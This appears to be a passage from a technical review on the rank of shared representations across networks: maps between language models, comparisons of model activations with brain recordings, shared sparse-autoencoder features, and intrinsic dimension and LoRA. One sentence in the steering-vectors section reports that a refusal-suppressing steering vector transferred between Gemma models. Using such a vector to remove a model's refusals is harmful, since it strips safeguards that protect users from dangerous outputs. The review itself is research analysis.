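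The main experiments did not vary rank, but the round trips give some evidence about it. Sending the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space and back limits the rank of the combined map to the dimension of the smaller space. For GPT-2 medium, that limit is 768 out of 1,024 dimensions, and the round trip raised the loss by 1.4%. For Gemma-2 9B, it is 2,304 out of 3,584, and the loss rose by 13%. These figures reflect the larger model's own activations more than what the models share, since training rewarded the round trip directly. They suggest that Gemma-2 9B makes some use of a great many directions, although a better rank-2,304 map might have raised the loss less.

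Chen and colleagues also transferred sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoder for Gemma-2 2B left 21% of that model's variance unexplained. After transfer to the 9B model without further training, it left 42% unexplained. They note that the rank of the transferred feature matrices cannot exceed the smaller model's width, which may account for part of the loss. In a pair of small Pythia models, training that started from a transferred autoencoder took 30% to 50% less computation to reach high accuracy than training from scratch.

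A full-rank map can still fail to transfer a particular direction. Chen and colleagues mapped steering vectors that make Gemma answer in another language. Steering the 9B model with a mapped vector from the 2B model gave German answers 83% of the time, against 85% with the 9B model's own vector. For Swedish the figures were 31% and 79%, for Greek 4% and 87%, and for Czech 0% and 55%. For French, the transferred vector did better than the native one, at 69% against 9%.

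Languages that were more frequent in the English-dominated web text used to fit the map tended to transfer better. This is likely because rare languages contributed little to the squared error, so minimizing it did little to make the map accurate along their directions. The same ordering by variance also hurt the sports probe, but a higher rank solved the problem there. This map already has no rank limit, so the remedy for Greek would be to include more Greek text when fitting it.

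Gorbett and Jana found a similar effect in embedding models. They mapped OpenAI's text embeddings into the space of Google's Gemini embeddings and applied a Gemini classifier with 14 topic classes. The classifier scored 98.6% when the map was fitted to the classification texts and 53.5% when it was fitted to unrelated Wikipedia and film-review text. Adding 128 texts from the task to the unrelated text raised the score to 94.1%. The models shared nearly all the information the classifier needed, and the score was low because the map was fitted to unsuitable data, as when Gabriel and colleagues fitted their shared space to prose alone.

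### Steering vectors and many-layer maps

Bello and colleagues likewise used an unrestricted map and reported no rank or variance data. They transferred steering vectors for 13 behaviors, such as narcissistic answers, from Gemma-2 2B to 9B. The transferred vectors' effects correlated with those of the 9B model's own vectors, with averages ranging from 0.73 to 0.98 depending on the behavior. A vector that stops the model from refusing harmful requests also worked when transferred either way between the two models. These transfers involve only a few directions in activation space, so they are weak evidence about rank.

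Their second piece of evidence involves many more directions. They used least squares to predict the feature dictionary of the 2B model's sparse autoencoder from that of the 9B model's, each with 16,384 features. The error had a norm of about 114, far below the errors for random matrices, and they consider this strong evidence of a linear relation.

A short calculation makes that doubtful. If every feature direction has length 1, as is usual, the 2B dictionary has a norm of √16,384 = 128. The regression has 3,584 predictors for 16,384 rows, so by chance alone it would explain 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared norm, leaving an error of 128 × √0.78, or about 113. The reported error is no lower than that. The random matrices could have given larger errors just because their entries were larger. A chance-level result is unsurprising, since the two dictionaries were trained separately and feature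 17 in one has no particular connection to feature 17 in the other. The steering results don't depend on this comparison.

Oozeer and colleagues, who mainly used a nonlinear map, got mixed or negative results with affine maps, according to Bello and colleagues.

A layer in one model may also correspond to several layers in another. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, compared all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from three families. To predict each target layer, their method, MATCHA, mixes all the source model's layers using weights that depend on the input, then applies a matrix and a small nonlinear network. They describe earlier work by Huang and colleagues (2025) as fitting linear maps between single pairs of layers and treating the choice of pair as a setting to tune.

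On new prompts, MATCHA's prediction was nearest to the correct target activations 81% to 85% of the time, depending on the models' relative sizes. The same design with only one source layer per target layer achieved 69% to 76%, and separate linear regressions between single layers achieved 54% to 63%. A probe that detects false answers also transferred better with MATCHA, though it was never very accurate. It ranked a random false answer above a random true one 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

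The main experiments vary the number of source layers, not the rank. They still suggest that a rank sweep between one layer of each model can miss information in the source's other layers. The amount of training data also happened to limit the rank of the linear regressions. Sudakov and colleagues trained on at most 1,030 conversations and used one token from each, so no regression between two layers could exceed rank 1,030, which is less than the width of any of the seven models.

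*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) deliberately limits the rank of the map it uses to transfer a direction associated with a capability. It finds the k leading directions of each model's activations by singular value decomposition, then fits a k × k matrix between the two sets, so the map has rank at most k. It chooses each model's directions separately, without considering the capability or how well the directions predict the other model's activations. The map sends any part of the capability's direction that lies outside the source model's k leading directions to zero, a weakness it shares with principal-component regression.

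### From language models to brain recordings

The most extensive sweep from language models has the human brain as its target. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn predicted people's brain activity as they listened to speech from a model's activations for the same words. They used three datasets:

- Podcast: nine people with electrodes on the surface of the brain heard a 30-minute podcast.
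- Cars 2: three people with electrodes inside the brain watched the film, which contains about 8,000 words.
- fMRI: eight people heard spoken stories in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen at points called voxels.

The sources were five trained language models (GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large) and a GPT-2 with random weights. Paris and Finn took activations from five depths in each model, from the input to the last layer. They predicted electrode activity at a series of moments before and after each word began. For fMRI, they included activations at four delays to account for the slow response of blood flow.

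They swept rank with ridge reduced-rank regression and, for comparison, with principal-component regression. For both, they refitted a ridge regression from the chosen directions and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity on held-out words or stories. They tested ranks that roughly doubled at each step and interpolated between them.

The 99% saturation rank for reduced-rank regression was in the tens in all three datasets, with a mean of 20 for Podcast. Paris and Finn summarize this as 1% to 3% of the models' dimensions. For principal components, the saturation rank was generally in the hundreds. The low-rank maps also often predicted held-out activity better than the full ridge regression did, whereas reducing the activations to principal components brought no such gain. The improvement therefore depended on which dimensions were kept.

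The directions that predict the brain evidently differ from those along which language models vary most. This is the clearest result of the sweep, and it holds at every saturation threshold tested. The small rank is harder to interpret, partly because it depends on how weak recording sites are treated. The saturation rule tracks the 10th to 90th percentiles of performance but leaves out any percentile whose best correlation is 0.005 or less. Without that cutoff, the saturation rank for some model layers rose by about 1,000. The cutoff is reasonable, since such small correlations are nearly all noise, but the claim of tens of dimensions applies only to sites with a measurable signal.

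### Transfer across people and datasets

A small set of directions could fit the quirks of particular recordings. To test this, Paris and Finn left out one person at a time, learned the directions from everyone else, and then fitted only the final map from those directions to the left-out person's activity. These directions again gave near-maximal accuracy at tens of dimensions. In the Podcast and fMRI data, they needed about as many dimensions as directions learned with that person's data included, and sometimes fewer. The difference was larger in Cars 2, which had only three people.

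Everyone within a dataset heard the same words, so these directions might be useful only for that material. Transfer between datasets is a harder test because the people, the material and usually the recording method all change. For all six combinations of source and target dataset, directions learned on the source reached good performance at a higher rank than directions learned on the target, but at a lower rank than the source's principal components.

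Some of the loss probably came from the change of text, because principal components, which don't use brain data, also transferred imperfectly. The losses for the two methods correlated at 0.58 across models, layers and dataset pairs. Differences in recording method or preprocessing could account for some of the rest.

Compared with the same number of principal components, the brain-predictive directions contained more information about a word's position in its sentence and about how uncertain GPT-2 was of the next word. The pattern of differences between the two sets of directions was similar in the two electrode datasets (correlation 0.70), but not between electrodes and fMRI (−0.11 and −0.12). If the low rank came from one fixed language space in the brain, we would expect the two recording methods to agree better. What each method can detect seems to affect which directions are selected.

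Some predictive information may not be about language itself. A word's loudness was easier to recover from the brain-predictive directions than from principal components, although the models received only a transcript. Paris and Finn suggest that the directions contain linguistic features that vary with loudness, which helps predict responses to heard speech.

The results for the untrained GPT-2 raise a similar doubt. In the fMRI data, its activations a quarter of the way through the network significantly predicted 316,842 voxels, compared with 342,502 for the trained GPT-2 at the same depth. An untrained network still receives the identity and order of the words, so a model can significantly predict most of these voxels without having learned anything about language. The counts don't measure how well each model predicted the voxels. In the Podcast data the difference was proportionally larger,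 with 197 electrodes for the untrained model and 435 for the trained one.

### How noise limits the rank

A shortage of recording sites cannot explain a saturation rank of about 20. The analysis used 1,200 electrodes for Podcast, 439 for Cars 2 and 618,587 voxels for fMRI, with several time points per electrode. But activity is similar at neighboring sites and at successive time points, so there are far fewer independent signals than targets.

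Many of the sites were also weakly related to any particular model. Paris and Finn kept every site that at least one model layer predicted significantly, but no single layer predicted more than 638 of the 1,200 electrodes in Podcast or 249 of the 439 in Cars 2. In any one sweep, at least 43% of the electrodes therefore showed no detectable relation to that layer.

A rough calculation indicates how few directions such data can support. Suppose a researcher predicts 439 electrodes from Llama 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096, using 6,400 words for fitting. Each extra direction needs about 4,096 + 439 weights. With independent noise and no ridge penalty, estimating them adds an error, summed over the electrodes, of roughly

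(4,096 + 439) / 6,400 ≈ 0.71

times the noise variance of one electrode.

If the language model could explain 1% of the variance at every electrode (a correlation of 0.1), it would explain 4.39 electrodes' worth of variance in total. Each direction must explain more than 0.71 electrodes' worth to improve held-out predictions, so at most six directions could do so, even if the explainable activity is spread over hundreds of dimensions. A ridge penalty and several time points per electrode would allow more, so six is not a prediction for the actual study, but it shows that a finding of tens of dimensions could result from limited data.

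The targets in the Llama sweep had no such noise, and that difference alone could produce a much higher saturation rank. Comparisons of brain activity between people, covered in the next section, also find many more shared dimensions than this sweep did.

Paris and Finn leave the cause open. The recordings may contain too little signal to support more dimensions, or the models may lack some of what the brain represents. Comparing models of different widths would help separate a limit in the recordings from one that grows with the model. A rank of 20 is 2.6% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions but 0.5% of Llama 3 8B's 4,096. If the recordings set the limit, the saturation rank should stay about the same as models get wider and rise when the same people listen to more hours of speech.

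## Evidence that sharing extends over many dimensions

Measures that score each direction separately detect far more sharing than a rank sweep does. In human visual cortex, one such measure detects directions shared across people beyond rank 100, and the number of images limits how many it can detect. The evidence for artificial networks is less direct. Four language models can use one dictionary with more than 10,000 shared features, and a rotation from language models into a vision–language model works better at full rank than at rank 300. These results make a shared subspace of only a few dozen dimensions unlikely, but they don't show how many dimensions networks share.

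### Scoring each rank separately

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex*, compared the brain activity of people who had viewed the same photographs in an fMRI scanner. Their rank-by-rank correlation works as follows for two people, X and Y:

1. Divide the photographs into a training set and a test set.
2. Compute the covariance between the two people's responses to the training photographs, XᵀY/n, and take its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ. Column k of U and column k of V are a matched pair of directions, one in each brain. The pairs run from the largest covariance to the smallest.
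3. Project the responses to the test photographs onto these directions. The covariance along pair k is the shared variance at rank k, written Σ_k(X, Y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with two viewings of the same photographs by one person. This gives Σ_k(X₁, X₂), the person's own reliable variance at rank k. Do the same for the other person.
5. Divide the shared variance by the geometric mean of the two people's own variances:

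r_k = Σ_k(X, Y) / √(Σ_k(X₁, X₂) · Σ_k(Y₁, Y₂)).

Step 3 is necessary because singular values are never negative, so even unrelated data would appear to share variance in the training set. If the two people have nothing in common at that rank, the expected covariance on test photographs is zero. Scanner noise differs between viewings, so comparing two viewings in step 4 keeps it out of the denominator.

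Dividing each component's shared variance by its total variance removes the variance weighting of an ordinary sweep. In the rotation example with the 1/k² spectrum, component 100 holds only 0.006% of the variance, so it hardly affects R squared. But all of its variance is shared, as it is for every component, so r_k is 1 at all 2,048 ranks. If the networks shared only their first four components, r_k would drop from 1 to 0 after rank 4.

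Weak directions are still harder to detect, so Gauthaman and colleagues average the results over ranges of rank, with about three ranges per tenfold increase in rank. Averaging makes weak sharing detectable, but it can't show which individual directions are shared.

Despite its name, r_k is not a true correlation at each rank, because the between-person and within-person directions come from separate decompositions. Suppose two noiseless networks encode the same two independent quantities, A and B. A has variance 10 in the first network and 1 in the second, while B has variance 1 in the first and 10 in the second. Both shared covariances are √10, or about 3.2, so r₁ is 0.32 and r₂ is 3.2, even though the networks encode the same information. Values near 1 at every rank therefore require similar variance spectra as well as shared content, and a low value can occur just because the two systems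 order their directions differently.

### What two brains have in common

The recordings came from eight people who each saw about 10,000 photographs, most of them up to three times. The analysis covered 12,000 to 18,000 visually responsive voxels per person. Within each person, reliable variance followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude of rank, with an exponent of about −1.6.

Comparisons between people could use only the 766 photographs that everyone had seen at least twice. Shared variance again followed a power law, with an exponent of about −1.5, over slightly more than two orders of magnitude. Each fit used seven eighths of these photographs, about 670, so no comparison could go beyond rank 669. The rank-by-rank correlation was high over much of this range, although variance specific to each person gradually increased with rank.

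Shuffling the photographs removed the effect, and the effect appeared again in a second dataset of object images. Gauthaman and colleagues also checked a region at the front of the brain that responds only weakly to images. The signal there was about a tenth as strong within one person and much less reliable between people.

Two standard methods would have missed most of this sharing. When the researchers matched voxels by anatomical position instead of fitting directions for each pair of people, they detected nothing shared beyond about rank 10. They also used representational similarity analysis, which tabulates how similar a person's responses are for every pair of images and then correlates two people's tables. The correlation stayed nearly the same when they reduced one person's data to ten principal components.

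Paris and Finn found far fewer shared dimensions, in the tens, between language models and the brain, but the two studies measured different things. Two brains may share many visual dimensions that no language model has, and averaging over ranges of rank can reveal directions too weak to improve a regression.

### Why a power law gives no single count

When variance follows a power law, the measured number of dimensions depends on how many components the researcher records. Suppose the variance of component k is proportional to 1/k^1.5, so that component 100 has a thousandth of the variance of component 1. The table shows two common measures of dimension for different numbers of recorded components.

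| Components recorded | Components needed for 99% of the variance | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 508 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | about 1,900 | 5.6 |

The first measure keeps growing, while the participation ratio barely changes because it depends almost entirely on the largest components. Depending on the measure, the same activity could be called five-dimensional or nearly 2,000-dimensional. Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that the dimension of visual cortex is ill-defined, and that published estimates probably reflect the number of images or recording channels.

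The method is linear, and a nonlinear description might need fewer coordinates. For example, a network could encode a single angle θ as sin θ, cos θ, sin 2θ, cos 2θ and so on. One number would then determine all its activity, but the activity would span as many linear directions as there are units. Networks can therefore share many linear dimensions without sharing many independent facts about the input.

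### Applying the measure to networks

Gauthaman and colleagues applied the rank-by-rank correlation only to brains, so they report no value of r_k for a pair of artificial networks. For shared dimensions in artificial networks, they cite separate work by Guth and Ménard and by Chen and Bonner.

The calculation would be easier for networks, which have little noise and so need no repeated viewings. A researcher could also use millions of inputs instead of 766.

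Differences in variance spectra would be a bigger problem for neural networks than for brains, whose spectra were very similar. For example, comparing Mamba with one of the transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied could give values far from 1 at many ranks just because two components dominate the transformer's middle layers. Rescaling or whitening both networks' activations first would reduce the problem.

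### One dictionary for four language models

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to look for shared content that a low-rank map would lose. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single autoencoder on activations from four language models: Qwen3 1.7B, Llama-3.2 1B, OLMo-2 1B and Gemma-3 1B. The activations came from a layer about 85% of the way through each model. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of 32,768 features.

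At each position where the four tokenizers' texts line up, every encoder scores all the features. The method normalizes the scores so that no model dominates, adds them up and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. Each decoder is trained to rebuild its own model's activations, and also to rebuild them from the other models' feature strengths. Half the time, the method selects features using only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that each model can later use the dictionary without the others.

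To measure how much the models shared, Ognev and colleagues selected 128 features separately for each model at each of 100,000 new positions. They counted a feature as used by a model if it was selected for that model at 0.1% of positions or more. By this count, 10,776 features were used by all four models, 1,650 by two or three, and 1,144 by only one. More than half the dictionary, 19,190 features, fell below the threshold in every model.

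The models also tended to use the same features at the same positions. On average, all four used the same 59 of their 128 features at a position, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These shared features alone explained 72.5% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 80.3% for all 128.

Some of the apparently private features were probably shared too. When Ognev and colleagues increased the sample from 20,000 positions to 100,000, only 22% of the features that had seemed specific to one model remained so. They then examined 66 of the remaining features whose strengths showed little or no measurable correlation between models. When they dropped the requirement that a feature be in the top 128, 41 of these also responded in other models, and 24 responded in only one.

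One model's feature strengths explained 74.9% of a second model's variance. The second model's own feature strengths explained 79.9%, and an autoencoder trained on the second model alone explained 83.1%. In an earlier version, one model's feature strengths explained 72.6% of the other's variance, while an unrestricted linear map explained 61.0%.

The comparison with the linear map gives the dictionary an advantage, because the method uses the target model to help choose the 128 features and to rescale the source's code, whereas a linear map takes only the source's activations as input. In a fairer test, the researchers chose the features from the source alone and fixed the scale in advance. They inserted the resulting activations into the target and scored its next-token loss, with 0 being the loss with average activations and 1 the loss with normal ones. The score was 0.94, compared with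 0.95 to 0.97 for the target's own code. But the target's next-token probabilities moved roughly twice as far from normal as with its own code, so the transfer still loses some detail.

Training created part of this agreement. In an early version, removing the reward for reconstructing one model's activations from another's reduced the variance explained between models from 60.2% to 4.2%. The typical correlation between models' feature strengths fell much less, from 0.87 to 0.70, although features were still selected jointly across models.

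Matching separately trained autoencoders avoids this problem, but randomness in training makes it understate what the models share. The best matches across models had a median correlation of only 0.45, and even two autoencoders trained on the same Qwen3 model from different starting weights reached only 0.77. The shared dictionary reached 0.79 when features were selected separately for each model.

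### More features than dimensions

The 10,776 features that all four models use cannot all have independent directions, because Gemma-3 1B has only 1,152 dimensions at this layer. Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This works when only a few features are active at once.

Suppose a network represents three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and strengths that are never negative. If feature 1 has strength 2 and the others are off, the dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If two networks both store these features this way, a linear map of rank 2 can carry all three from one to the other. This readout gives the wrong strengths when two features are active together, so it relies on the features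 being sparse.

A space with more dimensions has room for many more features. Ognev and colleagues tested the shared dictionary on artificial data by placing 512 known concepts in synthetic models with widths of 128, 192 and 256. The dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separate autoencoders did, even though the narrowest model had four concepts for every dimension.

The number of features active at once is more informative about rank than dictionary size. Suppose a network had to distinguish every combination of 59 features, at any strengths. Two combinations can involve 118 different features, so the network can generally tell all such pairs apart only if any 118 feature directions are linearly independent, which requires at least 118 dimensions.

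Real models don't have to distinguish every combination, because features occur together in regular patterns. The researchers also chose the number of active features, and the dictionary sometimes splits one concept into several features, such as the two they found for the word "United". The figure of 118 is therefore not a firm lower bound, but it makes a shared subspace of only a few dozen dimensions look too small for these four models.

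### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 vision models

A much larger comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026), found that sharing is a matter of degree. It covered 162 vision models with different architectures, training tasks and datasets. The researchers showed each model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations just before the output layer.

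For each model, a table S records how similar the model's activations are for every pair of photographs. S is approximated as WWᵀ, where W has a row for each photograph and 50 columns with no negative entries. Each column, called a dimension, lists how strongly each photograph expresses some property, such as being an animal or being red. These dimensions are not linear directions in activation space, since the similarity measure is a nonlinear function of distance.

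A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 models, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between two columns is the squared cosine of the angle between them. For each pair of models, the 50 columns of one were matched one to one with the 50 columns of the other to maximize total agreement.

The dimensions' universality scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model agreed at a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions fell well short of the practical maximum. In 80% of models, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

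The most universal dimensions, those that recurred most often, were also the easiest to understand. Volunteers looked at the photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They could find no common property for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped objects at least partly by concept. People were also asked which of three objects was the odd one out. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted their answers with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% expected by chance.

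Dimensions found mainly in one model mattered as much to that model's similarities as widely shared ones. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarity table. The loss had almost no correlation with the dimension's universality (0.01 across all dimensions). This counts against the strongest claim of extensive sharing, that networks differ by little more than a change of coordinates.

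However, a dimension can score low even when other models contain the same information. Suppose one model has a dimension for animals, while another has separate dimensions for mammals and birds, and the photographs contain equal numbers of each. The animal dimension can be matched with only one of the other two, and its squared cosine with either is 0.5, even though the two together contain all of its information. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot recover features in superposition.

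The study can't show how many dimensions the models share in total, because Mahner and colleagues fixed the number at 50 for every model. Two models with 2,000 directions in common would still be described by 50 dimensions each, with finer distinctions merged or left out. The researchers also tried numbers from 10 to 200 and report that their main results didn't depend on the choice.

### The rank of a rotation

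Murphy and Brostow found that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation in how their internal states affect their outputs. They gave every word a vector at a chosen layer:

v = Jᵀu.

Here u is the vector the model uses at its final layer to score the word. J is the derivative of the final state with respect to the state at the chosen layer, averaged over many texts. To a first approximation, v is the direction in which a small change to the chosen layer's state raises the word's score the most.

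If two models arrange these vectors at similar angles, a rotation fitted on some words should also work for others. The test was demanding because it included side effects, such as pushing a model toward "dog" raising "puppy" more than "carburetor". A rotated vector should produce the same pattern of effects as the target model's own vector. Between language models from different families, the two patterns had a rank correlation of 0.72 in late layers, compared with 0.78 for the best linear map.

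Agreement was weaker with image classifiers trained without text. Vectors rotated from language models into these classifiers had 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors, and vectors rotated in the opposite direction had 20% of the effect of the language models' own vectors. An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%. A rotation therefore captures most of what a linear map can transfer between language and vision, but even the linear map achieves only about a quarter of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

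The reason the angles match is still uncertain. Normalization layers, which rescale each state to a standard length, make the angles within a model meaningful, because stretching the space unevenly would change what the model computes. But they don't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles.

A rotation has full rank whatever the models have in common, so the rank of the fitted rotation doesn't show how many dimensions they share. The overall quality of the fit can't be converted into a rank either. Murphy and Brostow report a similarity of 0.77 between language models, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words. Their score is the normalized Bures similarity that Cloos and colleagues analyzed, which weights each component by its variance.

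Two other checks suggest that the agreement extends beyond a few dominant directions. Removing the ten largest directions from each model lowered the average cosine between rotated vectors and the target model's own vectors by only 0.016. Partly whitening both models before the rotation raised the cosine by 0.095. Whitening gives weak directions more influence, so it would probably have worsened the fit if those directions had been mostly noise or specific to one model.

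Murphy and Brostow also compared two ranks using Qwen3-VL 2B, a model that answers questions about images. They rotated vectors from four language models into its image-processing layers to make it report a different object from the one in the photograph. It named the new object in 74.1% of tests at rank 300 and 87.1% at full rank, which is 1,024, set by the width of those layers. When they rotated 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, which represent words by how often they occur together in text, it named the new object in 50.8% of tests.

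The models therefore share usable structure outside the 300 directions that the smaller map kept. The test involved only 12 kinds of object, so it doesn't show that naming them requires more than 300 dimensions. As with the sports probe, a map fitted on general words may include the relevant directions only when its rank is high. Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, so the result may not hold for a vision model trained on images alone.

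## Low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained network on a narrower task. It often works even when researchers adjust only a few hundred numbers, or allow only low-rank changes to the weights. These results concern the weights of a single network, so they don't show that the activations of two networks share a low-dimensional subspace. A low-rank change to a layer's weights normally gives a map of full rank between the layer's old and new activations.

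### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced the measurement for networks trained from scratch. They wrote a network's D weights as one long list θ and set

θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Here θ₀ holds the starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers that all start at zero. Training changes only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training, found by repeating the training with larger and larger values of d.

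Their toy example has 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a flat 990-dimensional surface of solutions. A random ten-dimensional subspace almost surely meets that surface and a nine-dimensional one almost surely misses it, so the method gives an intrinsic dimension of 10.

| Task and network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
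|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Digits with scrambled pixels, convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Digits with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet, convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

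Intrinsic dimension depends much more on the task and the type of network than on the network's size. Across 20 fully connected digit classifiers, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. The intrinsic dimension isn't small for networks trained on random labels or on ImageNet.

The threshold matters here as much as it does for a saturation rank. Li and colleagues chose a 90% threshold because the dimension needed to fully match ordinary training was unstable and sometimes nearly as large as D. The CIFAR-10 figures correspond to an accuracy of only about 50%.

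### Fine-tuning with 207 numbers

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to pretrained language models, with θ₀ set to the pretrained weights. Their tasks included MRPC, which involves judging whether two sentences are paraphrases and has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP, which involves the same judgment for pairs of questions and has about 363,000.

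RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, needed 207 numbers for MRPC and 774 for QQP. BERT-Base, a smaller, older model, needed 1,608 and 8,030. These figures come from a version of the method that also learns a scale factor for each layer. Without the scale factors, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 for MRPC and the same 774 for QQP. All these figures are upper bounds, because a random subspace is unlikely to be the best one of its size.

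Larger models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model and measured its intrinsic dimension every 10,000 steps on six tasks. It fell throughout pretraining for all six, although pretraining never used those tasks. They interpret pretraining as learning a framework in which a short description is enough to specify a new task.

The 90% rule makes 207 sound more impressive than it is. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) quotes an accuracy of about 91% for full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, so the threshold is about 82%. Always answering "yes" gives about 67%, because roughly two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases. Training 207 numbers therefore achieves only about 60% of full fine-tuning's improvement over always answering "yes".

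A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't mean that the weight changes have low rank. Each column of P has an entry for every weight in the network, and the entries for one 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix form a random matrix, which normally has rank 1,024. Adjusting the number that multiplies a single column can therefore make a full-rank change to every weight matrix.

### LoRA

Hu and colleagues were inspired by intrinsic dimension but limited the rank of the weight changes instead. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable product BA to it, where B has r columns and A has r rows. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so training begins from the pretrained network.

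"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" tested ranks 1 to 64 on GPT-3, whose width is 12,288. On WikiSQL, where the model translates questions into database queries, adapting two of the four weight matrices in each attention layer gave 73.4% accuracy at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 91.3% at rank 1 and 91.4% at rank 64, compared with 89.5% for full fine-tuning. Adapting only one matrix per layer gave 68.8% on WikiSQL at rank 1 and at most 70.5% at any rank, so the choice of matrices mattered more than the rank.

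Hu and colleagues compared adapters trained at ranks 8 and 64 in one layer and found only one direction that the adapters clearly shared. They suggest the remaining directions may be mostly noise from training.

A rank-1 update to two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers still has 4.7 million adjustable parameters, or 2 × 12,288 per matrix. That is over 20,000 times the 207 for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, so "low-dimensional" means something quite different in the two papers.

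### When low rank falls short

Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. For example, they noted that retraining the whole model could do better on a task in a different language from the pretraining data. More recent experiments suggest that the required rank depends largely on how much there is to learn from the training data.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. On two large datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, and those with lower ranks did so earlier. The AI hosting company Baseten (2025) found a similar limit in a medical note-writing task. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, while rank 8 and above still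 matched full fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, needed much less, and rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on math problems. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to the small amount of information in the rewards. Each attempt is marked right or wrong, which gives roughly one bit, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, more than enough to hold that information. By this explanation, a low rank can be enough because the training signal contains little information, just as a small number of recordings can limit the rank of a map to the brain.

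Some of LoRA's shortfalls have causes other than rank. With large training batches, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank. Adapting only the attention layers also did worse than adapting the other large layers, even with about the same number of trainable weights.

LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change can be enough, but unrestricted fine-tuning may still make changes of higher rank. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* measures changes by their stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. LoRA's changes often have a much lower stable rank than its rank limit allows. Yet raising the limit, even to the full dimension, often doesn't bring them close to the changes that full fine-tuning makes. The paper hypothesizes that LoRA is hard to optimize. If so, the rank of a trained adapter partly reflects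 the training method.

### From language to time series

*Reusable Low-Rank Subspaces Explain Why Cross-Modal Transfer Adapts with Tiny Updates* (ICML 2026) connects LoRA to the geometry of activations. It studies a language model fine-tuned to forecast time series, which are sequences of numerical measurements. LoRA recovers most of the benefit that full fine-tuning gets from language pretraining. The pretrained activations already concentrate in a low-rank subspace, and fine-tuning redistributes activity within it, whereas a randomly initialized network first has to build a compressed representation. The paper concludes that fine-tuning selects directions within reusable pretrained subspaces.

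Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) describe closely matching experiments in detail in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*. They used Qwen3-0.6B, which has a width of 1,024, and measured how many times more training steps a randomly initialized network needed than the pretrained one to reach the same forecasting error. The ratio was 6.8 for full fine-tuning, 5.2 for LoRA on the attention layers, and 2.3 for training only the input and output layers. The LoRA experiments used ranks of 4 and 8.

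Training those layers together with LoRA gave a ratio of 3.4, lower than LoRA alone, even though the combination could have learned the same solution. The ratios therefore depend on both how well training went and how many directions the task requires.

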